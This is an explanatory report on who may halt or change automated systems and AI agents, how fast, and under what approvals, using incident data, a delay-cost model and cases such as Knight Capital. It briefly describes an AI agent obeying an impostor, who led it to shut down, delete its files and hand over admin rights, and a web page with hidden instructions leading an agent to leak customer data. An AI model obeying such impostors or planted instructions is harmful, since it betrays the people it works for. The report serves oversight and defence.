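# Emergency authority to halt or change automated systems: who may act, how fast, and under what review

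## What emergency stop authority is and why approval steps build up

Emergency stop authority is a person's recognised right to halt or change an automated system at once, without the approvals normally required. Trading firms, power grids, refineries, hospitals and cloud providers all need someone to hold it, and so do companies that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision). The holder is usually the operator, the person on duty who watches the system and can act on it. An operator who can reach the switch but expects a reprimand for using it does not have this authority, because the right isn't recognised. The holder also needs access to the system, which a vice-president with every right to order a halt may lack if they have no working login.

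Halting a system means taking all or part of it out of action by cutting the power, suspending a process, or revoking the passwords and keys an AI agent uses to reach other services. Changing a system leaves it running but alters how it operates, for example by lowering its spending limit or restoring last week's version of the software. A halt only helps if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm and people can leave it alone. An escalator reaches a safe state almost immediately, but a refinery has to be shut down in sequence. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) notes that cutting a refinery's power out of order can cause the very release the shutdown was meant to prevent. The risk with a change is that the operator may wrongly predict how the altered system will behave. The scope of a halt or change is how much it affects, which can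 be one task, one agent, one service or everything.

### The stages of a stop

Suppose a retailer's AI agent issues refunds, and at two in the morning it starts paying some customers twice. First, someone has to detect the problem, perhaps through an alert on the total paid per hour. The operator then has to decide whether the pattern is a fault or the result of a product recall. If the rules require approval, she gets it, which may mean waking the manager who owns the refund service. She then stops the agent by suspending its access to the payment system. Finally, she confirms that the payments have stopped. This last step is more work than it sounds because a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a halt at one point may leave activity running at another.

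All five stages must fit between the first sign of trouble and unacceptable harm. Detection, decision, execution and confirmation are necessary because of the machine and the limits of human attention, while approval is a step the organisation added. The organisation can therefore remove it by rewriting a rule, though doing so has drawbacks.

Approval to stop a system is different from approval for the system to act. Many organisations have a person approve an AI system's actions in advance, but that doesn't settle who may stop the system or how fast. Where a person approves every action, refusing one stops only that task and doesn't affect actions already approved. ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. Some 36% said that humans at their organisation approve most AI actions before execution. Yet 56% did not know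 how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% thought they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. These answers are impressions, not results from timed drills, but people who don't know how long a halt takes have probably never rehearsed one.

### Where approval steps come from

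Approval steps exist for decent reasons, and anyone who wants to remove one should know which reason put it there.

Change control is the most general kind of approval step. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards institute, has organisations review each proposed change to a controlled system and approve or reject it before anyone implements it. Many do this through a committee called a Change Advisory Board. The worry is that a small edit to one component can break business functions that depend on it, and NIST notes that developers may not know about those dependencies.

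Separation of duties means that the person who writes a change may not also approve it, so that nobody controls a process from end to end. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, regulators commonly require this, and compliance managers want evidence of it.

Failed changes can also cause serious outages. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found that failed technology changes accounted for about a quarter of the high-severity incidents at the firms it reviewed. *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports from the same 2019 data that changes caused only 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents, so the incidents they do cause tend to be more severe than others.

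The remaining reason for approval steps is sabotage. If one person can stop a system alone, a disgruntled employee or someone impersonating an authorised person can too. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and an AI agent then shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Two-person control, under which a command runs only when two authorised people approve it, is the classic defence against insiders. NIST recommends it for selected commands but warns organisations to consider its risks where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

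These reasons have little to do with emergencies, but the approval chain comes to govern emergencies anyway, mostly because of how a "change" is defined. To halt a software system, an operator typically edits a setting, disables an account or rolls back a release, and any of these can count as a change to a production system. NIST's change control covers configuration settings and unscheduled changes, and one of its stricter options has software block every change until the designated approvals arrive. If an organisation adopts both the control and this option without an exception (a temporary departure from a normal rule), an emergency halt at two in the morning needs the same approvals as a database upgrade, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

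Some organisations respond to this problem by creating a faster committee. UCF IT's *ECAB Operating Procedures* (2023), from the University of Central Florida, define an emergency change as one that "must be introduced as soon as possible", and set out an Emergency Change Advisory Board procedure for all such changes to production systems. This may work well for an urgent software patch, but an operator who needs to halt a system must still go through a board. The NIST catalogue does not require this. It also lets organisations set their systems to halt processing automatically, without approval, when they detect an unauthorised change, and an organisation could give a person the same permission.

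Approval chains also lengthen when organisations respond to stability problems by adding heavier approvals. DORA describes a cycle in which these approvals slow releases down, so each release becomes larger and riskier and causes more stability problems. The added approvals may also do little to prevent failures. DORA found no evidence that formal review by people outside the team is associated with lower failure rates. In the FCA's data, Change Advisory Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and the regulator suggested that the boards may work more like air traffic control than a check on quality. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes.

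That last figure is evidence against the assumption that a change made in a hurry is bound to be worse, but it doesn't prove that haste is harmless. Emergency changes differ in kind from ordinary ones, many of them presumably passed through some quick approval, and the FCA thought that firms might take more care over them.

DORA recommends making the routine process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too, with review by a colleague and automated tests in place of a board. This is attractive because people under stress do better with a process they use every day. But it still needs a second person who is awake and reachable, and some emergencies don't allow enough time to reach one.

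### Needless stops and late stops

Emergency stop authority can go wrong in two directions. A needless stop is one that someone orders when nothing is seriously wrong. A late stop is a justified one that comes only after avoidable harm. (A stop that never comes is the extreme case.)

Perez illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee stopped the machine at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had earlier worried about the opposite error, needless stops. An emergency stop is abrupt and can injure riders, so the authority did not publicise its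 buttons for fear that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider whose clothing had caught in it.

An approval step reduces needless stops and sabotage, but it makes late stops more common. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, which is different for an escalator than for a hospital's drug-dispensing system. The Davis case also shows that a stop can come late without an approval step, since those riders didn't need approval to press the button.

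### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" hides most of the design problem, which he divides into four questions. What can people stop, at which point, how quickly and with what collateral harm? Who may stop it, and against whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify a stop? And whose knowledge counts in starting, checking or contesting one?

For an escalator, the four questions have trivial answers: the whole machine, anyone present, a visible accident, and common sense. On a railway, a passenger may raise the alarm, but drivers and controllers have to check it and deal with the trains behind. All four questions are harder to answer for AI agents. The developer, the company deploying the agent and the cloud provider can each stop part of it, each knows something different about the danger, and the agent may corrupt the evidence. In one of Perez's scenarios,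 an agent is overheating a connected oven and the only person at home is a child, who can see the danger but can't act on it through the system without an account. An approval chain settles only the second question, who may act, so an auditor who has found the approvers' names still needs answers to the other three.

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, to see how often stops happen. He developed his coding rules on 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 snapshot. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. They recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez decided hard cases himself and settled the remaining disagreements by rules he had set in advance. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI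 was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, the case counted as no stop, although the mall docked its robots within days. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the rest.

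All 972 could have been stopped in principle. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, no stop was available, 506 because the legal or institutional authority to carry out or compel a technically feasible stop was missing, and 126 because the technology was missing. These proportions vary greatly with how independently the system acts. The table combines Perez's published counts with figures derived by subtraction from his stop rates.

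| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available, unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic tool | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

In 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, a way to stop the system was available. The technology to stop it was missing in 30 incidents, and the authority was missing in 5. The agentic category includes vehicles and robots as well as software agents. Of the 30 cases with missing technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents, so these figures offer only limited guidance to a company running software agents.

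The numbers in the table are less certain than they look. The database records things that went wrong and were reported, so it will often omit successful stops that drew little attention. The two models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. In 273 of the 972 unstopped cases, they disagreed over whether a stop was available or merely possible. Perez counted these as available where no other rule applied, so the 340 may be too high. He also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, and changed 5. Judgments of how autonomous a system was, which the table's rows are based on, were among the least reliable.

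The figure of 506 depends heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to treat AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a gap in legal authority, because he reasoned that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Perez calculates that reversing the 78 cases in which the rule settled a disagreement would still leave the legal share at 68% or more. But that test moves only 78 cases. If all 249 moved to the technology column, missing technology would lead by 375 to 257. His broad claim that the gap is mostly legal therefore holds only if one accepts how he classifies this content.

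Another limitation for someone designing an approval chain is that "authority" in this study mostly means legal power, or whether a court, regulator or other body could have required a stop or carried one out. Perez did not code firms' internal rules about who may press the button. An operator who saw the trouble and had the means to end it, but waited for a manager to call back, would most likely appear among the 340 cases where a stop was available but nobody used it, alongside operators who noticed nothing and firms that preferred to keep the system running.

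## Working out how long an approval may take

A ten-minute wait for approval does little harm if the fault takes all day to cause damage, but the approval comes too late if the fault takes five minutes. So a designer has to know how long the organisation has before damage occurs, and how much of that time the other stages of a stop will take.

### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and unacceptable harm. Suppose the refund agent pays some customers twice, overpaying by $400 a minute, and the retailer has decided it can absorb a loss of at most $20,000. The time budget is then 50 minutes. Suppose also that the alert on total refunds takes 20 minutes to fire, the operator needs 12 to tell a fault from a product recall, and suspending the agent and confirming that payments have stopped takes 5. That leaves at most 13 minutes for an approval, including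 the time to find the approver, explain the problem and get an answer.

The inputs to this subtraction are easy to get wrong. One mistake is to count from the alert instead of from when the failure begins. On 27 February 2026, a faulty change to a safety filter began causing errors for customers of Google's Gemini models at 4:37 a.m. The automated alert reached engineers at 4:54, according to Google Cloud's incident reports (2026), so counting from the alert would have left out 17 minutes. Averages can also mislead. If diagnosis takes 12 minutes on average, it will take 20 on some nights, so the designer should subtract a slow but realistic time for each stage.

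Physical limits sometimes determine how long an approval may take. On 19 October 2026 (Pacific time), one of Google's UK data centres lost its mains supply at 22:53, and the generators didn't start because their controller registered a disconnected supply as live. The batteries were designed to last about five minutes. Staff on site tried to switch the building to a standby supply remotely, but the controller blocked the command, and the batteries ran out before they could complete the transfer another way. The servers lost power at 23:00, and automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers at 23:04. Google Cloud has since rewritten the emergency procedure so that the manual steps fit within the battery time, and site staff practise it twice per shift. The staff were trying to change a power supply, not to halt anything, but the time available for approving a halt can be worked out in the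 same way.

Process plants use a measure similar to the time budget, called process safety time. An article in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade magazine, describes a fault that passes an alarm point, then a trip point, where an automatic system activates, and finally an unsafe point. Process safety time is the time to the trip plus the time the automatic system then has to respond. The operator therefore has only the time between the alarm and the trip. Likewise, if a company's AI agent has an automatic spending cut-off and people are supposed to act before it, their time budget ends when the cut-off triggers.

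### When an approval is worth its delay

An approval step that fits within the time budget can still be not worth having. To see when, compare a rule that lets an operator stop a system at once with one that requires her to ask an approver first.

Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, given what the operator knows at that moment. If the alarm is false, stopping causes a loss *F*. The approver prevents a share *r* of these needless stops, so asking for approval first avoids an average loss of (1 − *p*)*rF*.

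If the alarm is real, the system goes on doing damage while the operator waits. A delay of *d* minutes at a loss of *L* per minute costs *Ld*. The approver will also wrongly refuse some share *s* of justified stops, and each refusal does further harm *H*. Asking first therefore costs *p*(*Ld* + *sH*) on average, and approval pays only if

(1 − *p*)*rF* > *p*(*Ld* + *sH*)

Solving for the delay gives the longest wait that is still worth having:

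*d* < [(1 − *p*)*rF*/*p* − *sH*] / *L*

If the right-hand side is negative, even an instant approval does more harm than good.

The value of *p* must be the operator's estimate after she has looked into the alarm. Suppose 30 in every 100 refund alerts are real, and she recognises nine in ten of the false ones. She then wants to stop the agent 37 times, 30 of them rightly, so *p* is 0.81 rather than 0.3. An operator who recognises more false alerts leaves fewer needless stops for an approver to catch. Suppose also that a needless stop costs $15,000 in delayed refunds and angry customers, and that the approver catches half of the needless stops and never refuses a justified one. Approval is then worthwhile only if it takes less than about four and a half minutes, although the budget allowed 13.

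The test also covers sabotage, because a malicious stop is a needless stop, often with a very large *F*. However, the test only works for harm that grows steadily. If the loss accelerates, or little happens until a battery runs flat, a single figure for *L* will be wrong, and the time budget is the better guide. Both limits always apply, so an approval may take no longer than the shorter one.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

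Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

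In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and had not retested the function. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

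The first sign of trouble came well before that, at about 8:01, when an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Counting from the first email, Knight had 89 minutes before the runaway trading began, which is enough for several layers of approval, but once the market opened it had almost no time.

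When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. Growing at their average rate, these positions would have passed $2 million within a second. The monitoring screen didn't show limits, raised no automatic alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account mixed trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions had come from.

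Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. Knight had no procedures for halting the router when it behaved abnormally or for guiding staff through a serious incident. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies, tied to profit-and-loss limits.

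The SEC's order does not describe anyone waiting for permission. Knight lost its time to diagnosis and a bad repair, so the case is no proof that approval chains cause disasters. It is useful here because it supplies a real value for *L*. Dividing $460 million by 45 minutes gives about $10.2 million a minute. (This is only an average. The $460 million is what Knight eventually lost on the positions, and the damage per minute must have varied.)

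The other values have to be guesses. Suppose the alarm has a 20% chance of being real, a needless stop costs $2 million, and the approver prevents 90% of needless stops and never refuses a justified one. On average, seeking approval first then saves $1.44 million but costs about $2.04 million for each minute of delay, so it saves money overall only if approval takes less than about 42 seconds. The table gives the break-even delay for other values of *p* and *F*.

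| Chance the alarm is real | Needless stop costs $2 million | Needless stop costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 min 21 s | 33 min |
| 20% | 42 s | 7 min |
| 50% | 11 s | 1 min 46 s |
| 90% | 1 s | 12 s |

Waiting several minutes for approval could be worthwhile only if the alarm was very probably false or a needless stop was extremely expensive. The screen showed billions of dollars in unexplained positions, so the chance that something was wrong was presumably much higher than 20%.

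These figures also make approval look better than it is, because they are based on an approver who never wrongly refuses a stop. If each wrong refusal lets the router run for another ten minutes, at a cost of about $102 million, then wrongly refusing one justified stop in twenty cuts the break-even delay from 42 seconds to 12. Wrongly refusing about one in fourteen cuts it to zero.

### All of the approvers or any of them

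How long an approval takes depends a good deal on how many of the approvers must agree. Suppose there are three, and each is reachable within five minutes with probability 0.9. If the rule requires all three, the operator gets approval in time with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If any one of them is enough, she fails only when all three are out of reach, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so she succeeds 99.9% of the time.

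Average waits differ just as sharply, and the approval test depends on the average because it counts every minute of delay. Under the exponential distribution, the standard model of random waiting times, someone who answers within five minutes nine times out of ten takes 2.2 minutes on average. Calling the three in turn and waiting for each takes an average of 6.5 minutes. Calling them all at once takes an average of 4 minutes if all three must answer, and 43 seconds if only one must. With the illustrative Knight figures, even the 43-second wait is slightly past break-even, before the approver has heard what the problem is.

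The figure of 99.9% assumes that the approvers are unreachable independently of one another, but their absences often coincide. If each approver always answers on weekdays but only 65% of the time at weekends, each still averages 90% over the week. The any-one rule then works about 96% of the time at weekends. Over the whole week it fails 1.2% of the time, twelve times as often as the independent calculation predicts. The all-three rule's average over the week rises to 79%, because the absences coincide, but at weekends it works only 27% of the time. Public holidays, company retreats and a shared time zone also make approvers unreachable at the same time.

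Nuclear risk analysts have long known that human failures can depend on one another. Hamza notes in the thesis *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* that even the first reactor safety study did not treat them as independent. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) have analysts assess the dependence between human errors before calculating the chance of success or failure. For an approval chain, the practical equivalent is to call every approver on a Sunday night and record who answers.

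### How fast people diagnose faults

Knight's staff spent their time working out what was wrong, and a designer needs some idea of how long that normally takes. The classic source is the US nuclear industry's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (NUREG/CR-1278). Analysts use its time curve to estimate how likely a control-room crew is to fail to diagnose an abnormal event within a given time. The chance of failure is high at first and falls as the crew has more time.

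The curve's shape is believable, but the data behind it are limited. In their companion guide, Bell and Swain acknowledge that there was relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making, and that the handbook's uncertainty ranges rest on subjective judgment. It would be a mistake to copy a number from the curve into the rules for an AI agent.

Simulators give more direct evidence. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed 105 runs by 12 operating crews on a full-scale training simulator. The crews used the plant's written procedures to identify which of five kinds of emergency they faced. Average diagnosis times ranged from 320 seconds for a loss of all feedwater to 625 seconds for an excessive steam demand, or roughly five to ten minutes. Jung also counted 11 misdiagnoses and 4 diagnoses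 that came too late. All 15 errors occurred in the three emergencies that included complicated versions, which made up 84 of the 105 runs.

These times come from licensed crews in training sessions, who had a procedure to follow and good reason to expect trouble, so a lone operator woken at night will probably be slower. But the times include every check in the procedure, and a simpler system might need fewer.

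These times are tolerable in a nuclear plant because crews start the procedure after the reactor has tripped, or shut down. Knight's staff had to diagnose a router while it was still trading. For fast faults, *Early initiation of safety systems*, from the UK nuclear regulator ONR, requires operators of nuclear sites to show that the safety systems can cope for a set period without human action. Control room staff may start a safety action themselves, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct one.

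Chemical and oil plants rely on people to respond to alarms. According to The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a consultancy's guide, sites typically require that operators have at least 10 to 15 minutes to respond from the control room, and considerably longer if someone has to go out to the equipment. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper from a safety consultancy, credits an operator with a 90% chance of responding successfully if there are ample signs that a shutdown is needed, the operator is trained and always watching, and there are more than 20 minutes to act.

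A 90% success rate means the alarm reduces the risk by a factor of ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, applies a stricter standard to any alarm credited with more than a tenfold reduction, treating it as a safety instrumented system, the same class as an automatic shutdown. All these figures are planning allowances, not measurements. Still, an industry with decades of practice assumes that a trained, alert person with 20 minutes to respond will fail one time in ten, and a designer without drill results should hesitate to assume a better rate.

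*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), posted by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces in full Google's account of its software outage on 12 June 2025. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change containing blank fields entered the system that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within its quota. Google's databases copied the change around the world within seconds, and the checking software crashed everywhere. Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. When they added the part of the software that failed, two weeks earlier, they had built a "red button" to switch it off, but the button was not ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the outage began. The rollout finished at around 40 minutes.

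Detection and diagnosis took 10 of those 40 minutes and execution took the other 30, so acting on a problem can take longer than finding it. Google's timeline has no entry for approvals, so it is unclear whether any of the 15 minutes between finding the cause and having the button ready was spent getting agreement.

Recovery took longer still. In the largest regions, the restarting servers overloaded the database they depended on, and one region needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. A shorter incident report from Google (2025) lists the start as 10:49 and the end of the main problem everywhere else as 12:48. If harm continues until the service is working again, the time budget has to include recovery.

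The outage also disabled the system Google uses to tell customers about outages, so its first notice went out about an hour late. Some customers lost their own monitoring because they ran it on Google Cloud. An approval chain can break in the same way if the operator reaches her three approvers through a chat service that runs on the system she is trying to stop. All three may then become unreachable at once.

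### Choosing an automatic trigger, one operator or an approval

The approval test also applies to diagnosis. An operator who investigates an alarm before stopping a system is, in effect, an approver for that alarm. Here *d* is the time she takes to investigate, *r* is the share of false alarms she recognises, and *s* is the share of real alarms she dismisses. The alternative is an automatic trigger that halts the system whenever the alarm fires.

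With the illustrative Knight figures, the operator fails this test. Even if she had diagnosed the fault in 320 seconds, the fastest average in Jung's simulator, the delay would have cost about $10.9 million on average, against $1.44 million saved by avoiding needless stops. A person should look first in the refund agent's case, because twelve minutes of investigation costs the retailer $1,440 on average and saves $9,450.

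A system should therefore have an automatic trigger if the time budget is too short for a person to diagnose the fault and act, or if investigating first would do more harm than the needless stops it avoids. Where nobody has run timed drills, ten minutes between the alarm and unacceptable harm is a reasonable minimum for relying on a person. That is the low end of the range process plants use, and about how long Jung's crews needed for their slowest diagnosis.

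If a person does have time, one operator should be allowed to stop the system alone unless an approval passes two checks. The approval must fit into the remaining minutes even at the worst hour of the week, and it must pass the approval test with *p* set to the operator's estimate after diagnosis. If it passes both, it should come from whichever of several approvers answers first. If nobody has answered when the time runs out, the operator should be free to act alone.

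For the refund agent, approval can therefore take no more than about four and a half minutes. A colleague at the next desk can approve in that time on a weekday afternoon, but a manager who has to be woken probably can't, so the night operator should act alone.

Some systems can't be put into a safe state without human judgment, so an automatic trigger isn't always possible. The designer can then slow the system down. If the retailer caps the agent's refunds so that a fault can overpay by at most $100 a minute instead of $400, the time budget grows from 50 minutes to 200, and the longest approval worth waiting for grows from about four and a half minutes to more than seventeen. The cap will delay some legitimate refunds on busy days, and the comparison should include those delays.

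## Deciding which actions an operator may order

Capping the refund agent's payments reduces the harm without halting anything. At two in the morning the operator could also block new refund requests, take away the agent's access to the payment system, or shut down every agent the retailer runs. Her choice affects how much legitimate work stops, what keeps running and how hard it is to restore normal operation. The retailer should therefore decide in advance which of these actions she may order.

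### From blocking new tasks to shutting everything down

The table lists the main actions, roughly from mildest to strongest, as they would apply to the refund agent.

| Action | What it stops | What keeps running | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new tasks | Refund requests not yet accepted | Cases in progress and queued payments | Easy, apart from the backlog |
| Slow down | Payments above a cap | Faulty payments below the cap | Easy |
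| Make read-only | New payments and edits to records | Reading, web requests, payments already sent | Easy |
| Remove one tool or credential | Whatever the agent did through it | The agent's other tools, and perhaps sessions already open | Fairly easy, but someone must check half-finished cases |
| Return to an earlier version | Faults that came with the new version | The agent, with the old version's faults | Harder if stored data has changed format |
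| Switch to a manual fallback | The agent's part in the work | Refunds, as fast as staff can process them | Slow, because staff must hand cases back |
| Shut down everything | All activity the retailer controls | Payments at the bank, emails already delivered | Hardest, because services may need restarting in order |

The order of actions from narrowest to broadest varies from one system to another. Removing a credential (a password or key) is a narrow action if only the refund agent uses it, but a broad one if the returns desk also logs in with it.

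None of these actions recalls a payment that the bank has accepted, and a payment that is halfway through needs its own rule. *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) describes a design for organisations of AI agents in which every request to an outside tool has a finish-or-cancel rule fixed in advance. A half-written email can be cancelled, but finishing is usually better for a payment. If the halt comes after the agent has paid a customer's refund but before it has recorded the payment, the next person to open the case will see an unpaid refund and pay it again.

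Other agents may also have used the faulty refund agent's output. Zhu's design treats everything derived from a contaminated record as unverified and stops it from spreading. An operator without that feature needs at least a list of the systems that read the refund agent's records.

Read-only access gives limited protection. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that an agent can leak data it has no right to edit if it can see private information, read outside content and make outbound connections. Hidden instructions in a malicious web page can then make the agent put customers' details into the next web address it visits. Even fetching a page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset on the receiving site. An operator who suspects a leak has to restrict where the agent can connect as well as what it can write.

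The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Turner reports that the NCSC also says stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that an organisation may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the underlying model. The NCSC published this interim advice on 20 August 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

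An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a convincing instruction to stop does little if the AI can keep using its tools. The model may run on another company's servers, the harness on the retailer's, and a login session on the payment provider's. The NCSC counts keys and open sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage, and says credentials should have the shortest workable lifetime. A key that expires after ten minutes limits the damage even if nobody remembers to revoke it. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent a separate identity, so that an operator can disable one without locking out the others.

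Heaton describes the NCSC's four levels of network restriction. At level 1, the agent has unrestricted internet access. Level 2 limits it to an approved list of destinations, and level 3 to the model's own service. At level 4, it has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox, a contained environment. The NCSC offers these levels as a guide to system design, but they could also serve as ready-made emergency settings. For example, moving an agent from level 1 to level 2 closes most routes for a leak while letting useful work continue. An agent at level 4 has no outside connection to cut, so the operator has to stop the computer that the model runs on.

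### Stop categories for machinery

Factories used emergency stops long before companies ran AI agents, and factory standards are more exact. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action start the stop, so a worker presses one button with no menu or confirmation box. The stop function must always be available and override the machine's other functions. Releasing the button must allow a restart but not trigger one. On a large installation, each button may cover a defined section, so the designer has to decide what each button stops and make that obvious to anyone who might press it.

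IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, describes what happens after the button goes down. It has three stop categories:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts at once, and the machine coasts to rest.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

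An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 suits a machine with a heavy spinning part, which may stop sooner under powered braking than by coasting. Category 2 is useful for ordinary pauses, but it leaves the machine powered, so the machine could move again if its controls fail.

Neither standard covers software agents, though the categories carry over fairly well. Revoking all of an agent's credentials at once resembles category 0. In a category 1 stop, the agent would finish or cancel its current actions under the preset rules and then lose its access. Pausing an agent while its credentials stay valid resembles category 2. Under the machinery standard, this would not count as an emergency stop, because a bug or another program could restart the agent with all its access intact.

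The weakness of a controlled stop is that the faulty system may have to carry out part of it. Software outside the agent should therefore run a timer and cut off the agent's access when time runs out, even if the agent has not finished. The timer should be shorter when losses mount faster. A minute of winding down is acceptable for the retailer but would have been too long for Knight Capital.

### When stopping does harm

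The EU AI Act requires that people be able to bring a high-risk AI system to a halt "in a safe state". Perez observes that laws of this kind rarely define a safe state. What is safe depends on which conditions the system was maintaining, and these can be hard to identify until someone turns the system off.

Late on 5 July 2013, a train driver parked 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about 11 kilometres from Lac-Mégantic. He set hand brakes on seven vehicles and left the lead locomotive running so its compressor would keep the locomotives' air brakes charged. Within the hour, that locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine, put out the fire and left after discussing the train with the railway's traffic controller. With no engine running, air slowly leaked from the brakes. Shortly before one in the morning, the train began to roll, and derailed in the town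 centre. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

Shutting down the engine was only one of the causes. The driver had set seven hand brakes, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that the train needed at least 17. He had tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test didn't reveal the shortfall. The running engine had made up the difference by keeping the air brakes working, and the people who turned it off had no reason to think of it as a brake. Shutting it down was the right response to the fire, but another step was also needed, such as starting another locomotive or setting more hand brakes.

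An AI agent can also maintain safeguards that fail when it is halted. If the refund agent keeps stolen cards on a block list by renewing each entry every hour, halting it will let the entries lapse. A designer can look for such dependencies by switching the system off in a test environment, leaving it off for longer than any real halt is likely to last, and recording what changes. A short test can miss delayed effects, as a check at Lac-Mégantic would have done five minutes after the engine stopped, when the train had not yet moved.

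A halt can also do harm because of where it leaves the system. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

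According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Waymo set up these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases, the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo gives no figures for how long the cars waited.

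Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a team can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 30 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The approval delay *d* in the earlier test therefore depends on the request load as well as the approver. It rises sharply when many systems run into the same problem at once, and a drill with a single request will miss this.

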